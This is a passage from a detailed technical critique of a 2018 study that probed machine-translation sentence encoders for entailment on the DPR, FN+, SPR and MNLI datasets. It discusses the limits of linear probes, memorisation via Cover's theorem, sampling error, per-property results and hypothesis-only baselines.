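$$s(v, u_1) - s(v, u_2) = b \cdot (u_1 - u_2).$$

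The context cancels out when the scores of two hypotheses are compared, because it raises or lowers the scores of all its hypotheses by the same amount. Suppose the context is "The antibody killed the virus", and the classifier correctly scores "The antibody caused the killing to happen" above "The virus caused the killing to happen". It then scores the first hypothesis above the second after any other context too, including "The virus killed the antibody".

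The table below combines both contexts with both hypotheses. The contexts contribute $2$ and $-1$, the hypotheses contribute $2$ and $-1$, and $k = -2$.

| Context | "The antibody caused the killing" ($b \cdot u = 2$) | "The virus caused the killing" ($b \cdot u = -1$) |
|---|---|---|
| The antibody killed the virus ($a \cdot v = 2$) | $2$: entailed, correct | $-1$: not entailed, correct |
| The virus killed the antibody ($a \cdot v = -1$) | $-1$: not entailed, correct | $-4$: not entailed, wrong |

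Three of the four predictions are right. To correct the fourth, $k$ would have to rise by more than 4, but this would make all four scores positive, so the classifier would mislabel the two pairs that are not entailed.

No other weights do better. For any contexts $v_1, v_2$ and hypotheses $u_1, u_2$, the scores on the two diagonals have the same sum:

$$s(v_1, u_1) + s(v_2, u_2) = s(v_1, u_2) + s(v_2, u_1)$$

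Both sides equal $a \cdot (v_1 + v_2) + b \cdot (u_1 + u_2) + 2k$. If the pairs on one diagonal are entailed and the pairs on the other are not, a classifier that got all four right would make the left side positive and the right side negative. That is impossible because the two sides are equal, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four pairs right, even if the encoder perfectly represents who killed whom.

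### How the limit affects DPR, FN+ and SPR

The recast datasets rarely pair the same two hypotheses with two different contexts, so the limit doesn't stop a linear classifier from fitting them. But the limit does affect what kind of rule the classifier can learn.

In DPR, every hypothesis repeats the wording of its own context, and the crossed pattern appears between words instead of sentences. The bee wanted pollen and the flower had it, but the other two pairings are false. If the encoder only added up a contribution from each word, the score would be a part for "bee" or "flower", plus a part for "wanted" or "had", plus a constant, and the classifier could again get at most three of the four pairs right. It can get all four only if the encoder has already combined the noun with the verb, for example by representing how plausible the whole event is.

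The context gives the classifier little help. Each DPR context has one entailed hypothesis and one that is not entailed, and $a \cdot v$ is the same for both, so the choice between the bee and the flower depends only on the hypotheses. The context can still serve as a reference point. If $a = -b$, the score becomes $b \cdot (u - v) + k$, which measures how far replacing the pronoun moved the sentence vector in the direction $b$. A linear probe on DPR therefore tests whether the encoder separates plausible events from implausible ones along a single direction.

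The limit is a bigger problem for FN+, because recognising a paraphrase means comparing two words. For example, the contexts "The work must continue" and "The talks must continue" can each be paired with the hypotheses "The labor must continue" and "The negotiations must continue". "Work" matches "labor" and "talks" matches "negotiations", but the other two pairings don't match. All four sentences are grammatical and plausible, so the answer depends only on how the words pair up, which is the crossed pattern. A linear classifier cannot learn the general rule that the new word should mean the same as the old one, although it can learn that "Friday had beautiful forecast" is an odd sentence. A low score on FN+ from this classifier is therefore poor evidence that the encoder lacks information about paraphrase.

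SPR suits a linear classifier much better, at least for some properties. Reisinger and colleagues' ratings of three killers gave twelve labels, and adding a number for the participant to a number for the property reproduces all of them. In this table, each score is that sum, and a positive score means "entailed".

| Participant | Caused the killing ($+1$) | Was sentient ($-1$) | Chose to be involved ($-3$) | Was aware ($-3$) |
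|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin ($4$) | $5$ | $3$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Untrained woman ($2$) | $3$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Antibody ($0$) | $1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ | $-3$ |

This works because the four properties all belong to a typical agent. The participants can be ordered from least to most agent-like, and each property has its own threshold on that scale. It stops working when patient-like properties are added, because they bring back the crossed pattern. The assassin caused the killing without changing state, while the judge changed state without causing the killing. A linear classifier can learn that some participants have more properties than others, but it can't learn that agents have one set and patients another unless the encoder has already combined the participant's role with the property in the hypothesis vector. This is a reason to expect uneven results across SPR's sixteen properties,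 even if the encoder captures them all equally well.

### Interaction features

One remedy is to give the classifier inputs that depend on both sentences. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, joined the two sentence vectors with their difference and their element-wise product, which multiplies the first number in one vector by the first in the other, the second by the second, and so on. Conneau and colleagues used the absolute difference in InferSent, the sentence encoder they trained on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues tried the same set of features:

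$$(u, v, |u - v|, u * v)$$

This has $8d = 4{,}000$ numbers. To see how it lifts the limit, suppose one position in the vectors records who did the killing, with $1$ for the antibody and $-1$ for the virus.

| Context | Hypothesis | $v$ | $u$ | Product | Absolute difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody killed virus | Antibody caused it | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ | entailed |
| Antibody killed virus | Virus caused it | $1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $2$ | not entailed |
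| Virus killed antibody | Antibody caused it | $-1$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $2$ | not entailed |
| Virus killed antibody | Virus caused it | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $0$ | entailed |

The product is positive exactly when the hypothesis is entailed, so a linear classifier with the product as an extra input classifies all four pairs correctly. The absolute difference works equally well, since it is zero when the sentences agree.

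The ordinary difference $u - v$ would make no new solution available to a linear classifier, which can already compute it by giving $u$ and $v$ opposite weights. Mou and colleagues made this point too, but adding the difference to the joined vectors raised their accuracy on the SNLI test set from 79.3% to 81.6%. Adding the product instead gave 80.7%, and adding both gave 82.1%. They concluded that the difference made a good solution easier to find. Because they trained the encoder and classifier together, a frozen encoder might not show the same benefit.

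Interaction features have two weaknesses. First, they compare each position in $v$ only with the same position in $u$, which is reasonable when both vectors come from the same encoder but misses relations between different positions. Second, the product and the absolute difference are symmetric, so they stay the same if the context and hypothesis are swapped. Entailment is not symmetric. "It just rained" makes it likely that "The ground is wet", but the ground can be wet for other reasons. Including $u$ and $v$ themselves makes the full set of features asymmetric, but Sileo and colleagues note that the asymmetric part then involves no interaction. They worried that such features favour word overlap over reasoning, and found that 12 of the 25 sentence-embedding models on the SNLI leaderboard in February 2019 used the full set.

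Their own solution adds products across positions. In the simplest case, with two positions, the extra feature is

$$v_1 u_2 - v_2 u_1.$$

Suppose the first position is high when a sentence means that it just rained, and the second is high when it means that the ground is wet. If the rain sentence is the context, $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, so the feature equals $1$. If the sentences are reversed, it equals $-1$. Multiplying every position in $v$ by every position in $u$ would be more general still, but with vectors of 1,000 numbers it would require a million weights for each label.

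### Adding a hidden layer

A hidden layer removes the limit even without interaction features. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. In the antibody example, one unit can compute $\text{ReLU}(v + u)$ and another $\text{ReLU}(-v - u)$. Their sum is $|v + u|$, which is 2 for the entailed pairs and 0 for the others. Hidden units can also combine different positions and treat the two sentences differently.

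Researchers have disagreed about how much of this power a probe should have. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues argued that if the vectors are good, a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from them. Most of the experiments in Belinkov's thesis use one hidden layer as a compromise between a classifier that is too weak and one that is too strong. Sileo and colleagues mention the objection that hidden layers can lead to worse sentence vectors, perhaps because the classifier can work with badly organised ones. That objection doesn't apply to a frozen translator, because it concerns encoders that are still being trained.

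In the 2017 tagging experiments, a linear classifier scored lower overall than one with a hidden layer but showed similar trends. This provides little evidence about entailment, because a tagging classifier receives the vector of a single word, whereas the main weakness of a linear classifier on entailment is that it can't compare two vectors.

Poliak and colleagues tested richer classifiers on entailment. One combined max pooling, the interaction features and a hidden layer of 500 units. In preliminary experiments, they also used a three-layer network. Neither changed their overall conclusions, although the first did somewhat better than the linear classifier on FN+. That improvement could have come from the pooling, the features or the hidden layer, because all three changed at once.

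These results make it less likely that the additive limit alone explains a low score. The classifier could still be the cause, especially on DPR, where the richer version has far more weights than training examples.

### Weights, examples and memorisation

The linear classifier uses 2,001 parameters to separate two labels, with 1,000 weights for each sentence and the constant $k$. The version with interaction features and a hidden layer has $4{,}000 \times 500 = 2{,}000{,}000$ weights between its inputs and hidden units, plus about 1,500 other parameters.

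| Classifier | Inputs | Parameters | Parameters per DPR training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, joined vectors | 2,000 | 2,001 | about 1 |
| Linear, interaction features | 4,000 | 4,001 | about 2 |
| 500 hidden units, joined vectors | 2,000 | 1,001,502 | about 500 |
| 500 hidden units, interaction features | 4,000 | 2,001,502 | about 1,000 |

SPR and FN+ each have over 120,000 training pairs, so even the largest of these classifiers has only about 16 parameters per pair there.

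A theorem by Thomas Cover from 1965 shows what one parameter per example means for a linear classifier. Take $p$ points described by $N$ numbers each, and give each point one of two labels. There are $2^p$ ways to do this. In how many of them can a flat boundary through the origin separate the two labels perfectly? Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer:

$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}$$

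The points must be in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. A classifier with a constant term also fits this description if each point gets an extra coordinate that is always 1, which makes $N$ the number of inputs plus one.

The four antibody pairs are a small example. Each has two numbers, $v$ and $u$, so $N = 3$, and the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The missing two are the crossed labelling and its reverse.

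For the linear probe on DPR, $p$ is about 2,000 and $N$ is 2,001. Whenever $p$ is no larger than $N$, the formula gives $2^p$, so a perfect boundary exists for every possible labelling, even a random one. With $N = 2{,}001$, the share of labellings that are separable falls sharply, from nearly all at 3,600 points to half at 4,002 and about one in a billion at 4,400. For a dataset the size of SPR, the share is practically zero.

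The classifier can still memorise DPR even though each context appears twice, which might seem to break the assumption of general position. For each of the roughly 1,000 contexts, the weights $b$ must give the entailed hypothesis a higher score than the other one. That puts about 1,000 conditions on 1,000 weights. The classifier must then place the boundary between the two scores for each context, and it has another 1,001 parameters for that, in $a$ and $k$.

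Orhan's derivation also shows that a perfect fit reveals little about new pairs. The derivation adds points one at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can also pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift of the boundary can put the new point on either side. With 2,000 points and $N = 2{,}001$, such a boundary always exists, so for any new DPR pair, some classifiers that fit the training data perfectly would label it "entailed" and others "not entailed". The classifier that training produces depends on the optimizer, the starting weights and when training stops.

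The theorem shows that these solutions exist, but training may not reach them. Sentences that differ in one word have similar vectors, and separating them may take very large weights. Stopping training when the score on development data gets worse also limits memorisation. Training the same classifier on random labels would measure how much it memorises.

The hidden-layer version can memorise at least as easily. Two ReLU units are enough to reproduce any linear function of its 4,000 inputs, so it can do everything that a linear classifier with interaction features can. For SICK, a small entailment dataset of about 10,000 pairs, Conneau and colleagues gave the interaction features directly to a linear classifier, which suits small datasets because it needs fewer parameters. Doing the same on DPR would remove the additive limit with only 4,001 parameters, but that is still twice the number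 of training pairs. By Cover's formula, a classifier with about 900 parameters could fit only a few in every million random labellings of 2,000 points. Getting that low with interaction features would require compressing each sentence vector from 1,000 numbers to about 220, which might lose the information about pronouns.

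## What the 2018 experiment found

Poliak and colleagues found that the translation encoders clearly beat the majority baseline on only one of the three recast datasets, SPR. On DPR, the encoders' accuracy was the same as guessing, and on FN+ it was slightly lower than that of a rule that always predicts "not entailed". The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset. The input sentences were always English, and each language column names the language the encoder's model had learned to translate into. The Arabic, Spanish and Chinese models were each trained on 2 million UN sentences, and the German model was trained on WMT data.

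| Dataset | Majority baseline | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese | German | White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 65.4 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | 57.5 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 80.5 |
| DPR | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.6 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 46.6 | 48.0 | – |
| MNLI, mismatched | 36.5 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 48.9 | – |

MNLI has a matched test set, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a mismatched set, with other kinds. The encoders beat the baseline by 10 to 12 points on both, so the classifiers worked about as well on unfamiliar kinds of text. But systems built for MNLI scored 81.1% and 83.2%, and even a model given only the hypotheses did better than the translation encoders.

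### Comparison with a network trained for entailment

The last column of the table shows results from a network that White and colleagues trained directly on the entailment labels. It starts from pretrained word vectors, and two LSTMs turn the context and the hypothesis into vectors of 100 numbers each. A three-layer classifier then predicts the label from the two vectors. The results give a rough idea of how much a network of that period could learn from each dataset, but comparing them directly with results from a frozen encoder would be unfair, because training adjusted the LSTMs along with the classifier.

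On SPR, White and colleagues' network beat the majority baseline by 15.2 points, and the translation encoders beat it by 6.7 to 8.8 points. A frozen encoder with a linear classifier therefore achieved about half the gain of a network trained for the task. Poliak and colleagues also compare their SPR scores with a 2017 system by Adam Teichert and others, which did better than both the encoders and White's network. The comparison is loose because Teichert's system received semantic role labels as input and its best result, 81.7, is an F1 score, not an accuracy.

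The gap is largest on FN+, which tests paraphrase. White and colleagues concluded that paraphrase was the easiest of the three phenomena for their network, yet it is the only one on which the translation encoders scored below the baseline. A linear classifier can match the baseline by setting its weights to zero and letting the constant term predict "not entailed". Scoring lower means the classifier learned patterns from the 124,000 training pairs that did not hold for the test pairs. Poliak and colleagues found the low score surprising because other researchers had used translation models to generate paraphrases.

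The score of 80.5% shows that FN+ contains something a network can learn and that a vector of 100 numbers is large enough to hold it, so the translation encoders did not fail for lack of space. They may have failed because a linear classifier cannot check whether two words match, or because the two end states contain too little information about a word in the middle of a long sentence.

DPR has no such reference point. White and colleagues' network scored 49.5% on it, so a score of 50% from a translation encoder could reflect the encoder, the small training set or the difficulty of the task. Rahman and Ng's own system, which ranked the two candidates for each pronoun, chose correctly 73.1% of the time in 2012, so the task is not impossible. Poliak and colleagues were not surprised by their low scores, because DPR often requires world knowledge. They also cite separate evidence that translation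 models handle pronouns badly.

### Interaction features

These are the results for the richer classifier, with max pooling, interaction features and a hidden layer:

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 65.4 | 73.6 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 73.7 |
| FN+ | 57.5 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.6 | 40.1 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
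| MNLI, mismatched | 36.5 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 41.1 |

FN+ accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.5 points, which put all four encoders above the baseline, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If the linear classifier's inability to compare words had been the main obstacle, removing that limitation should have raised accuracy much more. The encoders still scored more than 22 points below White and colleagues' network.

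MNLI accuracy fell for every encoder, by as much as 7.8 points. In principle, the interaction features and the hidden layer can't explain the drop, because a classifier that has them can still compute everything a linear one can. Either max pooling lost information that the end states contained, or training failed to find a good solution. In both cases, the score depends on choices unrelated to the translation model, and the effect can be large. The encoder trained to translate into German scores 48.0% on matched MNLI with one setup and 41.3% with the other.

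### Sampling error

Each score comes from a finite test set, and a different sample of pairs would have given a slightly different number. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

SPR has about 15,000 test pairs, so an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 0.36 points. DPR has about 1,000, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two-standard-error intervals are therefore about ±0.7 points on SPR and ±3.2 points on DPR. For FN+, with 14,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the small leads over the baseline with interaction features could easily be due to chance.

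The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but SPR has sixteen pairs for each participant. A classifier that misreads one sentence may get several of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that, on two popular tests of language models, taking such groups into account can make the standard error more than three times as large. With $m$ pairs in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of

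$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the SPR test set keeps each participant's sixteen pairs together, the worst case is that the classifier gets all sixteen right or all sixteen wrong. Then $\rho = 1$ and the standard error is four times as large, or about 1.4 points. Even then, the smallest lead over the baseline, 6.7 points, is more than four standard errors, so sampling error does not explain the SPR result.

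The DPR scores are suspiciously close to 50%. Poliak and colleagues report sixteen DPR accuracies, including those of classifiers trained on other datasets, and all lie between 49.8% and 50.4%. If the classifiers had guessed independently on each pair, only about one score in five would be within 0.4 points of 50%.

The structure of DPR offers an explanation. Since only one of each context's two hypotheses is entailed, a classifier that predicts the same label for both gets exactly one right. If the test set contains both hypotheses for every context, the accuracy is

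$$\frac{1}{2} + d\left(r - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the share of contexts for which the classifier predicts two different labels, and $r$ is the share of those contexts that it gets right. When $d$ is close to zero, the accuracy stays at 50% whatever $r$ is.

So the classifiers probably gave both candidates the same label almost every time. Replacing "the bee" with "the flower" moved the sentence vector too little to change the predicted label. This also suggests that the classifiers were far from memorising the 2,000 training pairs, because a classifier that had memorised them would have given different labels to the two candidates in many of the new examples, if only at random. A better way to score DPR would be to count the higher-scoring of the two hypotheses for each context as the classifier's choice. This could reveal a weak preference for the right answer that doesn't show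 up in the usual accuracy.

These standard errors don't include the variation between training runs. A translation model trained from different random starting weights would produce different vectors, and a classifier trained on them might score higher or lower. Poliak and colleagues give one score for each setting and report no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how large this variation is.

### Which proto-roles the classifiers predicted

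The overall SPR score doesn't show the large differences in accuracy between the sixteen properties. The next table gives the linear classifier's accuracy on each property, averaged over the four encoders.

| Property of the participant | Average accuracy | Majority baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was aware | 76.6 | 60.9 | +15.7 |
| Chose to be involved | 74.9 | 64.5 | +10.4 |
| Caused the event | 72.1 | 63.4 | +8.7 |
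| Existed as a physical object | 72.4 | 65.9 | +6.5 |
| Was sentient | 80.7 | 75.5 | +5.2 |
| Existed before | 68.5 | 64.8 | +3.7 |
| Described the location | 90.4 | 91.7 | −1.3 |
| Made physical contact | 84.0 | 85.8 | −1.8 |
| Changed | 63.1 | 65.1 | −2.0 |
| Moved | 89.9 | 93.3 | −3.4 |
| Existed after | 65.7 | 69.7 | −4.0 |
| Changed state | 61.0 | 65.2 | −4.2 |
| Changed possession | 89.1 | 93.9 | −4.8 |
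| Was stationary | 86.8 | 96.3 | −9.5 |
| Was used in the event | 34.7 | 55.2 | −20.5 |
| Existed during | 64.1 | 84.7 | −20.6 |

The classifiers beat the baseline on the same six properties for all four encoders. Poliak and colleagues observe that these properties are more typical of agents than of patients. That description fits awareness, volition and causation very well, but it fits physical existence less well, since a virus is a physical object whether it is the agent that kills or the patient that dies.

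The distribution of labels explains part of the pattern. Only 3.7% of the stationarity labels differ from the most common one, which leaves almost no room to improve on the baseline. But the distribution doesn't explain why the classifiers also fell short on "changed", "changed state" and "existed after", which have baselines between 65% and 70%, much like the six successes.

The strangest result is for "was used in the event", where the classifiers averaged 34.7%. Always predicting the less common label would have scored 44.8%, so their errors were systematic. A linear classifier that ranks participants by how agent-like they are would make this kind of error, because tools and materials are used in events, while the people who use them are typical agents. The additive limit makes it hard for the classifier to reverse the ranking for one property.

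The gain on awareness also needs checking, because the sources report different baselines. The paper gives 60.9%, but the poster by Poliak and colleagues gives 74.1%, which would reduce the gain from 15.7 points to 2.5. The paper's figure is more plausible, because anyone who chooses to take part in an event must be aware of it. If "not entailed" is the more common label for both properties, 35.5% of the participants chose to be involved, but the poster's figure would mean that only 25.9% were aware.

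The six gains therefore seem real, but they don't produce an overall advantage over always guessing each property's most common label, which would score about 75%.

### Parts of speech and sentence length in FN+

Poliak and colleagues looked for reasons why the FN+ scores were so low. Reading through examples, they noticed that many of the "not entailed" hypotheses had replaced a word with one from a different part of speech. Poliak (2020), in *Revisiting Recognizing Textual Entailment for Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, his doctoral thesis, gives an example in which "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the system creations". The second sentence is wrong because it is ungrammatical, whatever "creations" means. They used an automatic tagger to divide the development pairs according to whether the two words had the same part of speech, and got these accuracies:

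| Swapped words | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 52.9 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Different part of speech | 55.8 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 46.0 |

With the three UN encoders, the classifiers did better on pairs where the part of speech changed. Poliak and colleagues suggest that the sentence vectors may respond more to bad grammar than to a bad paraphrase, which would make FN+ a poor test of paraphrase. The evidence is thin. The difference is only 0.8 points for Chinese, and it is reversed for German. The paper also doesn't give the share of entailed pairs in each group. If most pairs with different parts of speech are "not entailed", a classifier that favors that label will do better on them without detecting any grammatical error.

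These numbers also conflict with the paper's accuracies for development pairs grouped by sentence length. Averaging those accuracies, weighted by the number of sentences, gives about 48.5% for Arabic and 55.4% for German, but the Arabic average should lie between 52.9% and 55.8%, and the German one between 46.0% and 50.2%. Swapping the two languages in one of the tables would remove the conflict, so a labelling mistake is likely. If the mistake is in the table on parts of speech, Arabic is the exception, and the three UN encoders no longer share a pattern.

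Sentence length could also have explained the low scores, since FN+ sentences are long. These are the development accuracies, as printed in the paper:

| Words in the context | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese | German | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 46.8 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 526 |
| 10–19 | 49.0 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 2,739 |
| 20–29 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 4,889 |
| 30–39 | 48.4 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 53.9 | 4,057 |
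| 40–49 | 47.7 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 2,064 |
| 50–59 | 49.1 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 877 |
| 60–69 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 444 |
| 70–79 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 252 |

Three of the encoders do much better on sentences of fewer than ten words, and accuracy for Chinese and German rises again at 40 to 49 words before it drops. These results only partly fit the claim in the paper's main text that the classifiers do not do noticeably better on shorter sentences, and the description in its appendix of a steady decline for Chinese and German as sentences get longer.

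For sentences longer than 60 words, the scores for Chinese and German are about 43% to 44%, close to the share of entailed pairs in FN+ as a whole. A classifier that predicted "entailed" for nearly every long sentence would get about that score. This behavior would not be surprising, because the classifiers never trained on sentences longer than 50 words.

Sentence length explains little of the overall result, because about 87% of the sentences have between 10 and 49 words and no encoder does well on them. The good scores on very short sentences may reflect the short distance between the changed word and the end states. But shorter sentences may also have a different share of entailed pairs, so testing this explanation would require a separate baseline for them.

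### Transfer between datasets

If an encoder represented meaning in a form useful for several kinds of inference, some of what a classifier learned on one recast dataset might help on the other two. These are the scores when Poliak and colleagues tried this:

| Trained on | Tested on | Majority baseline | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese | German | White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
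| DPR | FN+ | 57.5 | 48.0 | 55.9 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 19.2 |
| DPR | SPR | 65.4 | 45.4 | 57.1 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 65.2 |
| SPR | FN+ | 57.5 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 65.8 |
| SPR | DPR | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| FN+ | SPR | 65.4 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| FN+ | DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

No translation encoder beat a baseline by more than 0.4 points. For all four encoders, classifiers trained on SPR were slightly more accurate on FN+ than classifiers trained on FN+ itself. This is further evidence that the linear classifiers learned nothing useful about paraphrase from the FN+ training set.

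Poliak and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion from the first row. Their DPR-trained classifiers beat White and colleagues' network on FN+ by around 25 to 30 points according to their text, and by 28 to 37 according to the table. They suggest that a translation encoder may capture how pronouns can serve as a kind of paraphrase.

This advantage exists only because the comparison score is so low, at 19.2%. FN+ has two labels, so a classifier that ignores the sentences and predicts "not entailed" for a fixed share of them will score between 42.5% and 57.5%, far above 19.2%. Reversing every prediction would give 80.8%, slightly better than the same network achieved after training on FN+ itself. A network trained on a few thousand pronoun puzzles, which scored 49.5% on those puzzles, is very unlikely to have learned that much about paraphrase.

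The 19.2% on FN+ looks even stranger beside the network's other scores. After training on DPR, the network scored 65.2% on SPR and 65.7% on SNLI, almost exactly what it would get by always predicting "not entailed". Doing the same on FN+ would have given about 57%, so reversed labels or a misprint would explain the 19.2% better than any fact about pronouns.

The translation encoders show no transfer when compared with the majority baseline of 57.5%, since their scores range from 46.8% to 55.9%. The classifiers also had little to transfer, because they scored 50% on DPR even after training on it.

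The large differences between encoders in the first two rows don't require any difference in what they represent. Suppose a classifier predicts "not entailed" for a share $q$ of the pairs, whatever their true label. If a share $m$ of the pairs are in fact not entailed, its expected accuracy is

$$qm + (1-q)(1-m).$$

On SPR, where $m = 0.654$, the German score of 43.9% corresponds to $q \approx 0.30$ and the Spanish score of 57.1% to $q \approx 0.73$. On FN+, where $m = 0.575$, the corresponding values of $q$ are about 0.29 for German and 0.89 for Spanish. Predicting "not entailed" more often is enough to explain the Spanish lead on both datasets.

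### The target language

Poliak and colleagues conclude that the target language affects how well an encoder captures these phenomena. Spanish gave the best SPR accuracy with the linear classifier and the best result on five of the six properties that beat their baseline. They found the Spanish advantage most striking when a DPR-trained classifier predicted SPR or FN+ labels, but a different balance of predictions can explain those scores.

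The SPR lead is harder to dismiss. Spanish beat Arabic by 2.1 points, and if the pairs were independent and the two classifiers' errors unrelated, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired comparison when two models answer the same questions, with

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B).$$

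Both classifiers probably misclassified many of the same pairs, so the covariance should be positive and the true standard error even smaller. The results for individual properties are less convincing. Each property has only about 940 test pairs and a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Spanish leads the next-best encoder by at most 2.1 points.

However, Spanish loses its lead when the classifier uses interaction features. Its score falls from 74.2% to 72.7%, while Arabic rises from 72.1% to 73.6% and German comes first with 73.7%. Changing the classifier shifted these scores by about as much as changing the target language did. Small reporting errors also matter when the scores are this close. The paper gives the Chinese score as 73.6% in one table and 73.1% in another, and the poster has 71.2% for Arabic where the paper has 72.1%.

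German also leads on FN+ and DPR with interaction features, though only by fractions of a point. On MNLI, the best encoders with these features are Spanish and Chinese, although Poliak and colleagues describe German's lead as consistent. They acknowledge that they cannot generalise about particular languages because the leader changes. They also point out that the German model was trained on a different corpus, so its results could reflect the English sentences in that corpus rather than German.

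Better-controlled experiments have found small effects. Belinkov and colleagues compared encoders trained on 2 million UN sentences and found differences of about 0.5 points in semantic tagging, except for Chinese, which was slightly worse. With 200,000 sentences, the differences grew to 1–2 points. Belinkov reports in his thesis that even the small differences were mostly statistically significant, so the choice of test words alone is unlikely to explain them. Spanish had the highest semantic tagging accuracy with both amounts of data, which makes a slight Spanish advantage on SPR more believable.

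Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, controlled the comparison more tightly by using only UN sentences that exist in all six official languages, so every encoder trained on the same English text. Their classifiers received the encoder's state at a word and predicted which kinds of phrase contained it, such as a noun phrase or a question. To account for random variation, they trained 20 classifiers for each target language and task. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the five foreign languages, and the encoders did well or badly on the same kinds of phrase.

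The translation models varied far more in quality, with BLEU scores from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. BLEU scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but Spanish may be easier to translate into from English. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), which studied Arabic encoders translating into English, Hebrew and German, also found only a small effect of the target language. It found that better translation models generally produced better vectors. A small advantage for Spanish could therefore come from better translation rather than from anything Spanish grammar requires the encoder to represent.

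These experiments tested single words, not entailment between sentences, so they don't rule out a larger effect on proto-roles. Settling the question would take several translation models for each language, all trained on the same English sentences. The 2018 experiment had one model per language, and the German model was trained on a different corpus.

### Proto-roles or syntax

Poliak and colleagues cautiously conclude that translation encoders might learn most about proto-roles, do not focus on resolving pronouns, and may capture paraphrase poorly. On their poster, they state more bluntly that the encoders may not capture these phenomena and that the translation data may not require this kind of reasoning. The second possibility would explain the first, since training rewards an encoder only for information that improves its translations.

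In his thesis, Poliak kept the conclusions about proto-roles and the target language but largely withdrew the one about paraphrase. By then, researchers had built large collections of paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back, which would be difficult if translation models did not encode which sentences have the same meaning. He attributed the apparent conflict to flaws in FN+.

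The positive result on SPR has a different weakness. Poliak and colleagues consider it unclear whether the encoders capture proto-roles or just the syntax that goes with them. David Dowty's theory predicts that the participant with the most agent-like properties will usually be the grammatical subject, and the one with the most patient-like properties the object. An encoder that represents only grammatical structure would therefore help a classifier a good deal in predicting awareness, volition and causation.

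Reisinger and colleagues' three killers are all grammatical subjects, but only the assassin both knew about the killing and chose to take part. A classifier that relied on grammatical position would treat all three alike, so one could test for this by measuring accuracy on subjects alone. Poliak and colleagues don't report accuracy for subjects and objects separately, although the annotated sentences would allow it. If the classifiers still beat the baseline on subjects, position could not be the reason, but they might have learned only which nouns usually refer to people.

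## Whether the pairs test the intended phenomenon

Every SPR hypothesis names the participant it is about, so a classifier that knows which nouns refer to people can guess at sentience or awareness without the context. A researcher can measure how well such guessing works by training a model on only the hypotheses and labels. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did this for ten entailment datasets, including SPR, FN+, DPR and MNLI, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

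### The hypothesis-only test

Write $H$ for the hypothesis and $y$ for the label. If hypotheses gave nothing away, then

$$p(y \mid H) = p(y),$$

and no model could beat the majority baseline except by luck. A score clearly above that baseline therefore proves that the hypotheses contain clues. A score equal to it proves much less, because the model may have missed them.

The researchers adapted InferSent to read only the hypothesis and predict the label from its vector. The table compares this model's accuracy with the range that the four translation encoders reached with either classifier. The hypothesis-only scores for MNLI come from development data, and all other scores come from test data.

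| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Translation encoders, both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.57 | 72.1–74.2 |
| FN+ | 57.5 | 61.11 | 54.3–58.3 |
| DPR | 50.0 | 49.95 | 49.8–50.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.6 | 55.52 | 40.1–48.0 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 36.5 | 55.18 | 40.8–48.9 |

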